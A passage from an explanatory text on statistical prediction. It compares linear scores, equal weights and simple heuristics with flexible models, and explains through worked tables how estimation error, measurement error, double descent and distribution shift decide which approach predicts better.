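Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) show the same trade-off in *Homo Heuristicus* with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials, curves that can bend more often as their degree rises, to random samples of 30 observations. Each increase in degree improved the fit to the sample, but the error on new observations fell only up to degree 4 and then rose. They repeated the exercise with an invented temperature curve of degree 3. Polynomials of degree 2 predicted it better than polynomials of degree 10, even though only the latter can match the curve.

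### What each fitted weight costs

Fitted linear scores have variance too. The usual way to fit one is least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training data. Let p be the number of predictors, n the number of cases and s² the residual variance, meaning the variance that even the best linear score leaves unexplained. If the predictors are normally distributed, the expected estimation error is

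s²p / (n − p − 1)

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) give a proof in *Two models of double descent for weak features* and credit this case to Breiman and Freedman. Roughly, chance deviations in the sample give each weight an error with a variance of about s²/n, and the errors of p weights add up. The denominator in the exact formula is smaller than n because a sample with many predictors contains less information for telling their effects apart.

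Suppose an outcome has a variance of 1 and the best linear score of ten predictors explains 0.25 of it, leaving a residual variance, s², of 0.75. A score with equal weights explains 0.20, which is 0.05 less.

| Cases | Estimation error of fitted weights | Variance explained on new cases, fitted weights | Variance explained on new cases, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.39 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
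| 50 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 161 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

With 30 cases, the fitted weights do worse than predicting the average for everyone. They match equal weights at 161 cases and do better with more. This assumes the analyst already knows how to scale the equally weighted sum. If the analyst has to estimate that single number from the data too, the break-even point drops to about 146 cases.

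If equal weights lose L of the explained variance, the break-even sample size is p + 1 + ps²/L. Dawes recommends having at least 15 or 20 cases per predictor before expecting fitted weights to do better than equal ones, and the break-even point in the example is similar, at about 16. But the number depends heavily on L and s². If equal weights lost only 0.01, fitted weights would need 76 cases per predictor. If they lost 0.05 but the residual variance s² was only 0.20, five would be enough. Dawes also says the answer depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the predictors correlate. Fitted weights clearly did better for the psychiatric patients in his table, but that sample had 861 patients, far above the break-even point of about 100 given by the formula.

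In 1975, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth mathematically analysed how equal weights compare with fitted ones. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, early work of this kind indicated that equal weights succeed when the best linear score explains no more than half of the variance, there are at most ten cases per predictor, and the predictors are correlated. This is because fitted weights have an estimation error, which by the formula is 0.056 with ten predictors, 100 cases and half of the variance explained, and larger when outcomes are less predictable. When predictors are correlated, the loss from using equal weights is usually smaller than this error.

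In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, Dana and Dawes (2004) drew samples from large real and synthetic data sets, derived several sets of weights from each sample, and checked which set predicted best in the full data. Besides equal weights, they tried weighting each predictor by its own correlation with the outcome. They advised social scientists not to use regression weights for prediction unless errors were likely to be extremely small or there were more than 100 cases per predictor. A blog post, *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"*, criticizes the study because the test data included the data used for fitting. That overlap should have favoured regression, if anything.

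The advice is still too strong as a general rule. With a residual variance of 0.75 and 100 cases per predictor, equal weights predict better than fitted weights only if they lose less than about 0.008 of the outcome's variance. *Simpler Isn't Better*, which partly replicated the simulations, found that equal and correlation weights can perform quite differently when the true weights and correlations are within a range plausible for social science. It recommends keeping ordinary regression except in the very rare case that researchers have strong prior knowledge of how the weights relate to each other. Simulations can favor either equal weights or regression, depending on how unequal the true weights are.

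### Adding 45 interactions

Ten predictors form 45 pairs, so a model with every pairwise interaction has 55 weights. With 161 cases and a residual variance of 0.75, the estimation error rises from 0.05 to 0.75 × 55/105, or 0.39. If the interactions explain a share v of the outcome's variance, the total error is (0.75 − v) × (1 + 55/105), which falls below the linear score's 0.80 once v exceeds about 0.23. This threshold is lower than the 0.34 increase in estimation error because whatever the interactions explain also reduces the residual variance, and with it the estimation error.

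That is nearly as much as the ten predictors explain without interactions, and interactions this strong would be surprising in most data on people. The figure is approximate because the formula assumes normally distributed predictors, and the product of two normal variables isn't normal. If interactions explained 0.04 of the variance, about what a perfectly learned interaction added in the earlier product example, the larger model would need roughly 850 cases to beat a fitted linear score.

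Lin and colleagues' calculation leads to the same general condition. If the environment doesn't change and some simplifying assumptions hold, the linear score predicts better when the flexible model's extra estimation error exceeds the variance of the nonlinear pattern it learns.

Counting only the terms in the final model can understate the risk of overfitting. *What you see may not be what you get* (2004), an introduction to overfitting for medical researchers, counts every predictor, interaction and nonlinear term that the analyst tried on the data at any stage. If an analyst tries all 45 interactions and keeps the three that look best, the count includes all 45, and those three probably look stronger than they are. The same happens when someone picks three predictors for a linear score from 50 candidates.

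### Contests between simple rules and fitted models

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested simple rules on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. Each task was to say which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Earlier studies had tested regression, but not equal weights, on new cases, so Czerlinski and her colleagues tested every method both on the data used to fit it and on new data.

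One of the rules, take-the-best, bases each decision on a single predictor. To judge which of two German cities is larger, it starts with the predictor that has most often been right, which might be whether a city has a major-league football team. If only one city has a team, the rule picks that city. If both or neither do, it moves on to the next predictor. Another rule, Minimalist, does the same but takes the predictors in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the averages. Guessing would get 50% right.

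| Method | Predictors used per decision | Correct, same data | Correct, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the original sample best but lost nine points on new data, while the other methods lost four. The variance formula predicts this pattern for small samples, although equal weights scored only one point higher than regression on the new data.

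This contest was mostly between linear scores. Take-the-best uses predictors with only two values, such as whether a city has a team, so it makes the same choices as a weighted sum in which each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, such as 8, 4, 2 and 1. The results are therefore evidence about ways of choosing weights, and don't show how a linear score compares with a nonlinear model.

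Nick Chater and colleagues made that comparison on the city data in 2003, testing take-the-best against a neural network, a decision tree program and two methods that compare each new case with stored examples. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the training data contained up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind when it contained more. But Chater and colleagues had tested the models on all the cities, including those used for training, which favours models that overfit. Henry Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 using only new cities, and take-the-best won at every sample size. Across 20 data sets, he found that this was usually the case.

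Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result by variance. Nearly all of the rival models could reproduce any pattern of choices that take-the-best makes, so its advantage can't come from lower bias. To test the explanation, they compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version that accounts for overlap between predictors by ordering them according to how well each one works on the pairs that earlier predictors left undecided. The greedy version fit the training data better, but on new cities it did no better than the neural network and the decision trees, because a small sample gives poor estimates of how predictors overlap.

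Ignoring the overlap between predictors doesn't always help. Gigerenzer and Brighton used two artificial environments to compare take-the-best, which ignores overlap, with a greedy version that accounts for it. Take-the-best won in one environment but lost in the other, where the predictors were uncorrelated and their importance fell steeply, even though it has no bias there. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both environments. Which method wins can also change as the sample grows, so a single accuracy figure can be misleading.

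### Regularisation

The regression in these contests was free to follow its training data as closely as it could, and so were the 55 weights in the interaction example. Analysts rarely leave a modern flexible model this free. They use regularisation, a penalty or limit that holds the model back. Ridge regression, for example, chooses the weights that minimise

squared error on the training data + θ × sum of squared weights

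A larger θ shrinks all the weights towards zero. If the analyst penalises only the interactions, a very large θ removes them and leaves an ordinary linear score.

For the 161 cases, we can assume that the 45 interactions together explain 0.04 of the variance in equal shares, and that no two terms in the model are correlated in the sample. The second assumption simplifies the arithmetic but understates the estimation error. The square of each interaction's true weight is then 0.04/45, or 0.0009, and the error variance of its estimate is 0.71/161, or 0.0044. The best fraction of each estimate to keep is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0044), or about 17%.

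| Treatment of the 45 interactions | Added error on new cases |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.040 |
| Fit them without a penalty | 0.198 |
| Fit them and keep 17% of each weight | 0.033 |

The penalised model is nearly linear and predicts slightly better than the linear score. With more cases, it would keep more of each interaction. Lin and colleagues likewise argue that good regularisation can keep a flexible model's estimation error small and let it learn an almost linear relationship when one suits the data.

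This is a strong reply to the argument from variance. It means that a small sample is a reason for restraint, and a strictly linear form is only one way to get it. In practice, the analyst doesn't know the right penalty and usually chooses it by testing several on held-out cases, which adds some error in a small sample. We should therefore expect a linear score and a well-regularised flexible model to come out close when the sample is small, with neither reliably ahead. (Models pretrained on many other tables can also bring in information about which patterns to expect.)

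Equal weights are an extreme form of regularisation, similar to dividing a portfolio equally among its assets. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) changes the ridge penalty so that it pulls the weights towards those of a simple rule, such as equal weights or take-the-best, instead of towards zero. When the penalty's strength, θ, is zero, the method is ordinary least squares. As θ grows without limit, the weights approach those of the simple rule and the data stop affecting them. An analyst can therefore choose weights between the fitted and equal ones, and should usually move towards the fitted ones as data accumulate.

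### More weights than cases

According to the formula for estimation error, the expected error grows without limit as the number of predictors approaches the number of cases, because n − p − 1 approaches zero. For a long time, this seemed a good reason to avoid having nearly as many predictors as cases. But many neural networks have far more parameters (the numbers a model estimates, such as weights) than training cases, and they can fit every case exactly and still predict well.

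Belkin and colleagues show how this can happen even in linear regression. They fit a model to 40 cases, using a random selection from 100 unrelated predictors. In their example, the predictors together account for a variance of 1 and noise for 0.04. The last column of the table applies their formula to an outcome like the one in the earlier examples, with a signal variance of 0.25 and a noise variance of 0.75.

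| Predictors in the model | Expected squared error, little noise | Expected squared error, much noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 1.95 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 35.3 |
| 42 | 25.4 | 36.7 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 2.69 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 1.72 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 1.41 |

The error peaks where the number of predictors is close to the number of cases, then falls again. Researchers call this double descent because in many examples the error also falls before it climbs to the peak.

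With 40 predictors and 40 cases, exactly one set of weights fits every case. That set also fits all the noise, which often requires enormous weights. With 100 predictors, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the method uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution. As the number of predictors grows further, the weights needed to fit the noise get smaller and distort new predictions less.

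The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that double descent is consistent with the split into bias and variance, because variance can fall again once a model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. In linear regression, ridge regression approaches the minimum-norm solution as its penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts the weights in small steps and reaches the same solution if it starts near zero. So a model with 100 weights and 40 cases is more constrained than its parameter count suggests.

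*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) replaces the parameter count with a measure of effective complexity. With this measure, the two descents become two similar U-shaped curves over about the same range, one for ordinary least squares and one for the minimum-norm method. Belkin and colleagues cite a result by Hastie and others that double descent disappears when the analyst chooses the best ridge penalty. The peak in the table therefore results largely from using no penalty where one was badly needed.

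The second descent helps only under strict conditions. In the random-selection model, using all D predictors is best only if the ratio of signal to noise exceeds D / (D − n − 1), which is about 1.7 here. This threshold is always above 1, so more than half of the outcome's variance must be predictable. In the noisy column the ratio is one third, and the model with all 100 predictors does much worse than predicting the average. Belkin and colleagues also find that if the analyst can add predictors in order of their true importance, the best model has no more predictors than cases. They expect the second descent to matter when there are many predictors, each too weak for the analyst to choose between them. Those conditions are very different from those of a risk score built from a dozen predictors chosen by experts.

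### When fitting the noise does no harm

In double descent, the error falls again but may stay high. Benign overfitting is a stronger result, in which the model's predictions approach the best possible ones as the sample grows, even though the model still fits every training case exactly, including the noise.

*Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo, 2026) summarises the conditions for benign overfitting in linear regression that Bartlett and colleagues established in 2020. Most of the signal must lie in a few strong principal components, which are weighted combinations of the predictors that capture most of their variation. The remaining components must far outnumber the cases, and each must explain a similar, negligible share of the variance. The strong components then pick up the signal, while the noise spreads over the many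 weak ones and barely affects new predictions.

The weak components have to be similar in size as well as numerous. The relevant count is their effective rank, which is the squared sum of their variances divided by the sum of their squared variances. A thousand components with equal variances have an effective rank of 1,000. If their variances instead fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective rank is only 34, because the noise concentrates in the largest few.

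Recent work extends these conditions to other measures of weight size. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) still requires the number of cases times the noise variance to be negligible compared with an effective rank. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) covers a wider class of models and data but still requires far more nuisance directions than cases.

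Flexible models with few inputs don't meet such conditions. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) reviews results on kernel methods, which predict from the training cases that most resemble the new one. When the number of inputs is fixed, the standard kernel method that fits every training case exactly never reaches the lowest possible error, no matter how much data it has. With enough noise, it often does worse than a predictor that ignores the data.

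*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes a middle category, tempered overfitting, in which the extra error stays bounded but doesn't vanish. It cites a proof that, for a simple kind of noisy data, small neural networks overfit benignly when the number of inputs is at least of the order of n² log n, but show tempered overfitting with one input. For 161 cases, n² log n is about 130,000. Benign overfitting is therefore good evidence against judging a model by its parameter count, but it gives little reason to let a flexible model fit its training data exactly using ten noisy predictors.

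Economic data come closer, because a few common factors drive many series. Carriero and colleagues found the double-descent curve in US data on inflation, personal income, industrial production and unemployment. But such data sets typically have only 100 to 200 series and 200 to 700 time periods, too few series for benign overfitting. The researchers therefore generated synthetic copies of the predictors with the same estimated common factors and new noise. They proved that as the number of copies grows, the method approaches kernel ridge regression, a penalised method that here gives more weight to past periods with similar factors.

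This method, combined with a simple linear forecast from each series' own past, beat a standard model based on a few common factors for 92–99% of the monthly series, depending on how far ahead it forecast. The gains were small at short horizons and larger at long ones. Carriero and colleagues conclude that the extra parameters help because they amount to a form of regularisation that suits the structure of the data, not because they are valuable in themselves.

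## How measurement error removes nonlinear patterns first

With enough cases, a flexible model can overcome estimation error and learn any curve or interaction present in the recorded data. But measurement error in the predictors weakens curves and interactions in those data more than straight-line trends, so even the best possible prediction from noisy predictors may be close to linear. Schulz and Ritter (2026), in *Measurement noise limits the advantage of nonlinear models over linear models*, derive a formula for this loss and argue that it often explains why flexible models fail to beat linear ones on medical data.

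### A threshold seen through noisy readings

Suppose a disease affects 10% of people whose true blood pressure is below the population average and 30% of people above it. A doctor may have only one reading per patient, which also depends on the time of day and the patient's nerves. If error makes up half of the variance in readings, someone with an exactly average reading is equally likely to have a true pressure above or below the average, so the best estimate of their risk is 20%. The table gives the best estimates for other readings, assuming true pressures and errors are both normally distributed.

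| Reading, in standard deviations from average | Chance that true pressure is above average | Best estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 10.5% |
| −1 | 16% | 13% |
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| +1 | 84% | 27% |
| +2 | 98% | 29.5% |

Measurement error turns the jump in risk into a gentle slope. If doctors knew the true pressures, a straight line would explain 64% of the variance in risk. With the noisy readings, a straight line explains 95% of the variance that any model could explain. A flexible model can add almost nothing, even though risk still jumps just as sharply at the true threshold.

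When a predictor is measured with error, people with the same reading have a range of true values. The best prediction for that reading is therefore the average of the predictions we would make from those true values. Averaging makes a straight line less steep but keeps it straight. It rounds off a bend, and it almost removes a pattern that rises and falls several times within the range.

Toxicologists disagree about how often measurement error hides nonlinear patterns in their data. Some population studies show harm rising in a straight line from the lowest exposures, with no safe dose, while animal studies of the same substances suggest a threshold. One explanation is that people differ in sensitivity, which would make the straight line real for the population as a whole. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* points to measurement error instead, because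 errors in estimating each person's exposure also make the observed pattern look straighter.

### The reliability formula

Reliability is the share of a predictor's variance that is signal rather than error, so the blood pressure readings have a reliability of 0.5. Schulz and Ritter calculate what noise does to a more complicated relationship by splitting the noise-free relationship into pieces by order. The order-1 piece is the best linear score. Order 2 contains products of two predictors and squares of single predictors, order 3 contains three-way products and cubes, and so on. The pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the whole relationship. The earlier split of XY into a linear score and the leftover term (X − 0.5)(Y − 0.5) is an example.

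The product of two predictors shows where the formula comes from. Let X and Y be standardised, normally distributed and unrelated, with reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂. The best estimate of X from its noisy reading has a variance of ρ₁, compared with 1 for X itself, and the best estimate of Y has a variance of ρ₂. If the errors are independent, the best estimate of XY is the product of these two estimates, and its variance is ρ₁ρ₂. Noise therefore reduces a straight-line effect once and a pairwise interaction twice. If all predictors have the same reliability ρ, the general rule for a pattern of order k is

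surviving variance = clean variance × ρᵏ

| Reliability | Straight-line effect | Pairwise interaction | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 16% | 6% |

A flexible model can beat the best linear score in squared error by at most the total surviving variance of the pieces of order 2 and higher.

Suppose that straight-line effects explain 30% of an outcome's variance and pairwise interactions another 20% when the predictors are measured without error. If each predictor has a reliability of 0.5, these shares fall to 15% and 5%. Measurement error has then halved the variance a linear score can explain and cut the extra variance a flexible model could explain by three quarters.

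Measurement error also increases the sample a complex model needs to gain this smaller lead. By the earlier formula for estimation error, a model with ten predictors and all 45 interactions would need about 170 cases to beat a fitted linear score if the predictors were free of noise, and about 780 with the noisy predictors. Schulz and Ritter suggest that when predictors are already very noisy, doubling the standard deviation of the noise multiplies the required sample by about 16. They call this a heuristic because it combines an exact result about noise with a worst-case estimate of how hard the pattern is to learn.

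Lin and colleagues, discussing a one-predictor version of the formula, warn that noise doesn't turn curves into lines. Suppose risk is high at both extremes of a predictor and low in the middle, with no overall upward or downward trend. Noise makes this U-shape shallower, but a linear score still predicts nothing, and only the flexible model can use the pattern that remains. The linear score catches up with the flexible model only if the relationship had a straight-line trend before the noise was added.

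### Earlier versions in epidemiology and psychology

Epidemiologists have long called the order-1 case regression dilution. Random error in measuring an exposure makes its estimated effect too small. Hutcheon, Chiolero and Hanley (2010), in *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias*, explain that a larger sample makes the wrong estimate more precise but does not correct it. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* notes that random error also makes a curved relationship look more linear.

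Psychologists worked out the order-2 case because many of their theories multiply two variables, such as the theory that job performance equals ability times motivation. In 1983, Busemeyer and Jones, in *Analysis of Multiplicative Combination Rules*, used an earlier result by Bohrnstedt and Marwell to show how easily a study could miss such a product. If a test measures ability with a reliability of 0.8 and a rating measures motivation with a reliability of 0.2, and the two are unrelated, their product has a reliability of only 0.16. Correlation between the predictors reduces this loss, and can raise the product's reliability from 0.25 to as much as 0.40 when both measures have a reliability of 0.5.

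*Machine Learning and Psychological Research* applied the idea to machine learning. In its simulations, the choice between a flexible model and regression depended on measurement quality, regardless of sample size. Schulz and Ritter add a single formula that covers every order, and they state the result as a limit on the flexible model's lead. They also checked the proof by computer.

### Repeated measurement

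More cases bring a flexible model closer to the best prediction from the noisy predictors, but that prediction is still blurred. Measuring the same people again and averaging the readings reduces the blur, because independent errors partly cancel. If one reading has a reliability of ρ, the average of m readings has a reliability of mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The table applies this formula to the example above.

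| Readings averaged per person | Reliability | Variance explained by straight-line effects | Variance explained by interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| No error | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Schulz and Ritter tested this with artificial data in which they knew the true curve and the noise had four times the variance of the signal. With one reading per case, a flexible model predicted almost no better than a linear one. As they averaged more readings per case, up to 16, both models improved, but the flexible one improved more.

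Averaging removes only the part of the error that changes between readings. The volume of a brain region, for example, depends partly on the size of the person's head, and that part is the same in every scan. If head size is unrelated to the outcome, it adds noise that averaging more scans cannot remove. The test-retest reliability reported in medical studies includes this variation as signal, so it is an upper bound on the reliability in the formula. Pooling data from many hospitals can lower reliability, because differences between scanners add noise.

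Epidemiologists also correct for noise statistically. *Reflection on modern methods* (Morgan, Cook and colleagues, 2019) discusses how many participants a study must measure again to correct for regression dilution. These corrections estimate the effect of the true exposure, which is a different goal from predicting with noisy readings. Suppose an outcome rises by 1 for each unit of a true value, and readings have a reliability of 0.5. The corrected slope is 1, but the best slope for predicting from a reading is 0.5. Applying the corrected slope to raw readings would predict no better than using the average for everyone.

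Errors in the outcome act differently from errors in the predictors. Suppose careless diagnosis raises the outcome's variance from 1 to 2. The linear score still accounts for 0.30 units of variance and the interactions for 0.20, so the flexible model's possible lead in squared error is unchanged. The extra noise makes the patterns harder to estimate, but a larger sample can make up for that.

### The test on 140 prediction tasks

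Schulz and Ritter built 140 prediction tasks from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 British volunteers. The predictors came from body composition, blood tests, heart scans and three kinds of brain scan. The outcomes included age, blood pressure and diagnoses such as depression. For each task, they trained a linear model and a flexible one (kernel ridge regression) on 10,000 people.

Only 20 tasks showed a measurable gap in accuracy between the two models. In 30 others, neither model predicted the outcome better than a trivial guess, and in the rest the two tied. The researchers then added artificial noise to the predictors and retuned both models at each noise level. In 19 of the 20 tasks with a gap, the gap shrank faster than the linear model's accuracy. The exception, predicting blood pressure from a brain scan, started with a gap of only 0.007 of the variance.

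This is good evidence that noise harms nonlinear patterns first in real medical data. However, the formula implies that the gap should shrink at least as fast as the square of reliability, and the median fitted exponent was only 1.7. Schulz and Ritter attribute this to real data departing from their assumptions, which include normally distributed predictors and additive normal errors that do not depend on the true values. In simulations, the general pattern also held for several other error distributions. Errors whose size depends on the true value, as in brain connectivity measurements, are a more serious problem.

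The experiment also doesn't show why the two models tied in most of the tasks. Adding noise can erase a gap, but researchers would have to reduce the existing noise to show that it had hidden one, and UK Biobank lacks the same-session repeat measurements this would require. Some of the ties probably have other causes. The body composition measures have published reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.95, high enough for most of a pairwise interaction to survive unless much of the reproducible variation is irrelevant to the outcome. All 20 gaps were in tasks with a numerical outcome. About half of the tasks had yes-or-no outcomes, and for these Schulz and Ritter compared the share of people each model classified correctly, a measure that can hide real differences in the predicted probabilities.

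Across tasks, the gap between linear and nonlinear scores had a correlation of −0.02 with the reliability of the type of measurement. If noise were the main reason for ties, one might expect larger gaps where measurements are more reliable. Schulz and Ritter reply that reliability only multiplies whatever nonlinear structure exists, and that this structure varies far more between tasks than reliability does. That follows from the formula, but it also means that comparisons across tasks provide little support for their explanation. The least reliable measurements, of connections between brain regions, produced no gaps. This fits the explanation, but it is only one type of measurement, and 10,000 people may also have been too few for a gap to appear.

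### Finding the cause of a tie

A linear model and a flexible one can tie in accuracy because noise has hidden the nonlinear patterns, because the sample is too small to learn them, or because the predictors already contain them, as with the kidney filtration rate. They can also tie because the relationship is linear. The accuracy figures look the same in all four cases, so Schulz and Ritter propose changing the data and checking whether the accuracy gap changes. The table shows how each change should affect a tie that has a single cause.

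| Cause of the tie | Many more cases | Averaging repeated measurements | Using rawer predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy predictors | Little or no gap | Gap opens | Little or no gap if equally noisy |
| Too few cases | Gap opens | Gap may open | Little or no gap |
| Predictors already contain the curve | No gap | No gap | Gap may open |
| Linear relationship | No gap | No gap | No gap |

With rawer predictors, a flexible model may start to outperform a linear one without predicting any better than before. If an analyst replaces the filtration rate with creatinine, age and sex, the flexible model may be more accurate than the linear model only because the linear model has got worse.

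Schulz and Ritter also suggest adding noise as a test when there is already a small gap. By their formula, however, extra noise shrinks any nonlinear gap, regardless of why the gap is small. Reducing the noise is a more informative test, but it takes more work because researchers have to measure people again.

### Proteins and genes

Knowing how the predictors were made can rule out some causes without an experiment. Blood proteins and genetic variants are useful to compare because flexible models have done well with proteins and poorly with variants.

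*Proteomic risk scores for predicting common diseases* (Smith, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) used 2,919 blood proteins from about 53,000 UK Biobank participants to predict 27 diseases over 15 years. It compared a neural network with elastic net, a regularised linear model that drops many of its predictors. The study measured accuracy with the C-index, a version of AUC for events that happen at different times, and treated differences under 0.02 as ties. The neural network was more accurate for 11 diseases, the linear model was more accurate for two, and they tied for 14.

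Schulz and Ritter cite this as a case where reliable measurements, a large sample and real nonlinear patterns came together. The count of 11 makes the evidence for that look stronger than it is. The neural network's largest lead, 0.20, was for multiple sclerosis, which only 167 participants developed. Smith and colleagues tested on a fifth of the data, so that comparison used about 33 cases. The linear scores were also very sparse, and three used a single protein. A linear model that kept more proteins might have closed some of the gap, and the neural network also had the benefit of pretraining. Published reliabilities for these protein measurements range from 0.40 to 0.90, so a pairwise interaction could keep between 16% and 81% of its variance.

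Laboratories can read genetic variants almost without error, so laboratory error can't explain why linear models do so well with them. In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict 28 traits and diseases using data from 125,000 UK Biobank participants. The networks' r² (the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes) was typically 93% as high as that of standard linear genetic scores.

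Kelemen and colleagues also trained the same networks without the steps that make them nonlinear. The full networks' median r² was about 7% higher, which suggests that the data contain some nonlinear patterns, though not enough to make up for the networks' other disadvantages. One problem is that the study's roughly 1.2 million variants form some 700 billion pairs, each a possible interaction. A weighted sum can also capture much of the effect of interactions, as it did with the product of two positive predictors. Even when the researchers simulated a trait that arose entirely from four-way interactions, the nonlinear networks did only about 10% better than the linear ones.

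Incomplete measurement can create nonlinear patterns as well as hide them, even when the laboratory readings are accurate. A study may not record the genetic variant that causes a disease, only neighbouring variants that people tend to inherit with it. Two neighbours together may indicate the missing variant better than either does alone, which looks like an interaction between them. In simulations where every true effect was additive and some causal variants were missing, Kelemen and colleagues found that nonlinear networks still beat linear ones by 1.6%. The reliability formula doesn't cover this case because the number of copies of a variant a person carries (zero, one or two) doesn't follow a normal distribution.

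Type 1 diabetes is an exception among genetic predictions. In a study of about 414,000 UK Biobank participants, *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics* reports that a neural network beat a regularised linear model by 0.04 in AUC. Geneticists have found strong interactions among the immune-system genes that affect the risk of autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes.

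## What happens when conditions change after training

Estimation error and measurement error are reasons to doubt complex models even when conditions stay the same. Complex models may also overfit to the conditions their training data came from. Whether a linear score does better when those conditions change depends on what changes.

### Different cases or a different relationship

Suppose a hospital fits a risk model to patients of all ages, and a clinic with mostly elderly patients then uses it. The mix of patients has changed, but an 80-year-old with the same test results may face the same risk in both places. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) call it covariate shift when only the mix changes.

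In concept shift, the same recorded values go with a different outcome. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give the example of food stamps, a US benefit whose eligibility rules differ between states. A household in one state may receive it while a household with the same recorded details in another state does not. The outcome can also become more or less common overall, which Gardner and colleagues call label shift. They note that almost every real change is an unknown mixture of all three kinds of shift.

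Covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the risk for each kind of case does not, is no reason to replace a curve with a straight line. If a model has learned the correct risk at every age, it remains correct for any mix of ages. Hand similarly argues that a rule fitted at one clinic will work at another with different patients if the recorded predictors cover everything that matters and the model's form can match the true relationship, though he thinks only a brave person would assert that both conditions hold. The second condition favours flexible models.

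A linear score might have an advantage under concept shift, which appears to be common in tables of recorded predictors. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) contrasts such tables with other kinds of data, where covariate shift dominates, and gives missing variables as the likely reason for the difference.

### How much of a pattern has to carry over

Lin and colleagues derive a condition under which a linear score beats a flexible model after a concept shift. They first ignore estimation error. They split the true average outcome for each set of predictor values into a linear score and a nonlinear remainder that is uncorrelated with every linear score. The shift changes the remainder from g₁ in the training environment to g₂ in the new one, but leaves the mix of cases and the linear part the same.

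The flexible model has learned both the linear part and g₁. The linear score has learned only the linear part. In the new environment, their squared errors, apart from noise, are

flexible model: average of (g₂ − g₁)²

linear score: average of g₂²

Expanding the first square and subtracting the second gives

flexible − linear = average of g₁² − 2 × average of g₁g₂

Lin and colleagues define A as the average of g₁g₂ divided by the average of g₁². If v is the variance of the old nonlinear pattern, the nonlinear model's error minus the linear score's error is v(1 − 2A), so the linear score has the lower error whenever A is below one half.

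The quantity A measures how much of the old pattern carries over. If the pattern keeps its shape but shrinks to 30% of its height, A is 0.3. If the pattern reverses, A is negative. The table assumes that the pattern keeps its shape, that its variance in the training environment is 0.10, and that the outcome's total variance is 1.

| A | Flexible model's error | Linear score's error | Linear score's gain |
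|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.100 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.064 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.049 | 0.009 | +0.04 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.000 | +0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.225 | 0.025 | +0.20 |

At A = 0.3, the flexible model's predictions include the whole pattern, so they are off by 70% of it. The linear score leaves the pattern out and is off by 30%. Any unrelated new pattern adds the same amount to both errors, and so does a change in the linear part, provided the mix of cases stays the same.

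Estimation error raises the threshold. If fitting the flexible model adds D more estimation error than fitting the linear score, the linear score wins whenever

A < 1/2 + D / (2v)

With v = 0.10 and D = 0.04, the threshold is 0.7. If D rises to 0.10, the threshold reaches 1, so even a pattern that carries over completely isn't worth learning. This is the same break-even point given earlier for an unchanging environment.

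The formula assumes that estimation errors are not systematically related to how the pattern changed, which Lin and colleagues call a strong simplification. A regularised model violates this assumption because regularisation systematically understates the old pattern, which helps if the pattern has since shrunk. Lin and colleagues also say that the threshold of one half applies only when error is measured as squared error and the mix of cases stays the same.

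### How an unrecorded factor makes a pattern unstable

A relationship in recorded data can change even when the underlying causes work as before. Suppose a graduate student's later rating by the faculty depends on recorded predictors X and on how well prepared the student was, U, which nobody recorded:

rating = linear score of X + a × U + noise

The best prediction from the records replaces a student's preparation, U, with the average U among students with the same X. The prediction therefore depends on how preparation is related to X, which can vary between environments even when a, the effect of preparation, stays the same.

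In the earlier example, selective colleges relax their harsh grading. Low grades from these colleges then become a clearer sign of poor preparation, so the interaction between grades and selectivity disappears, even though preparation matters as much as before.

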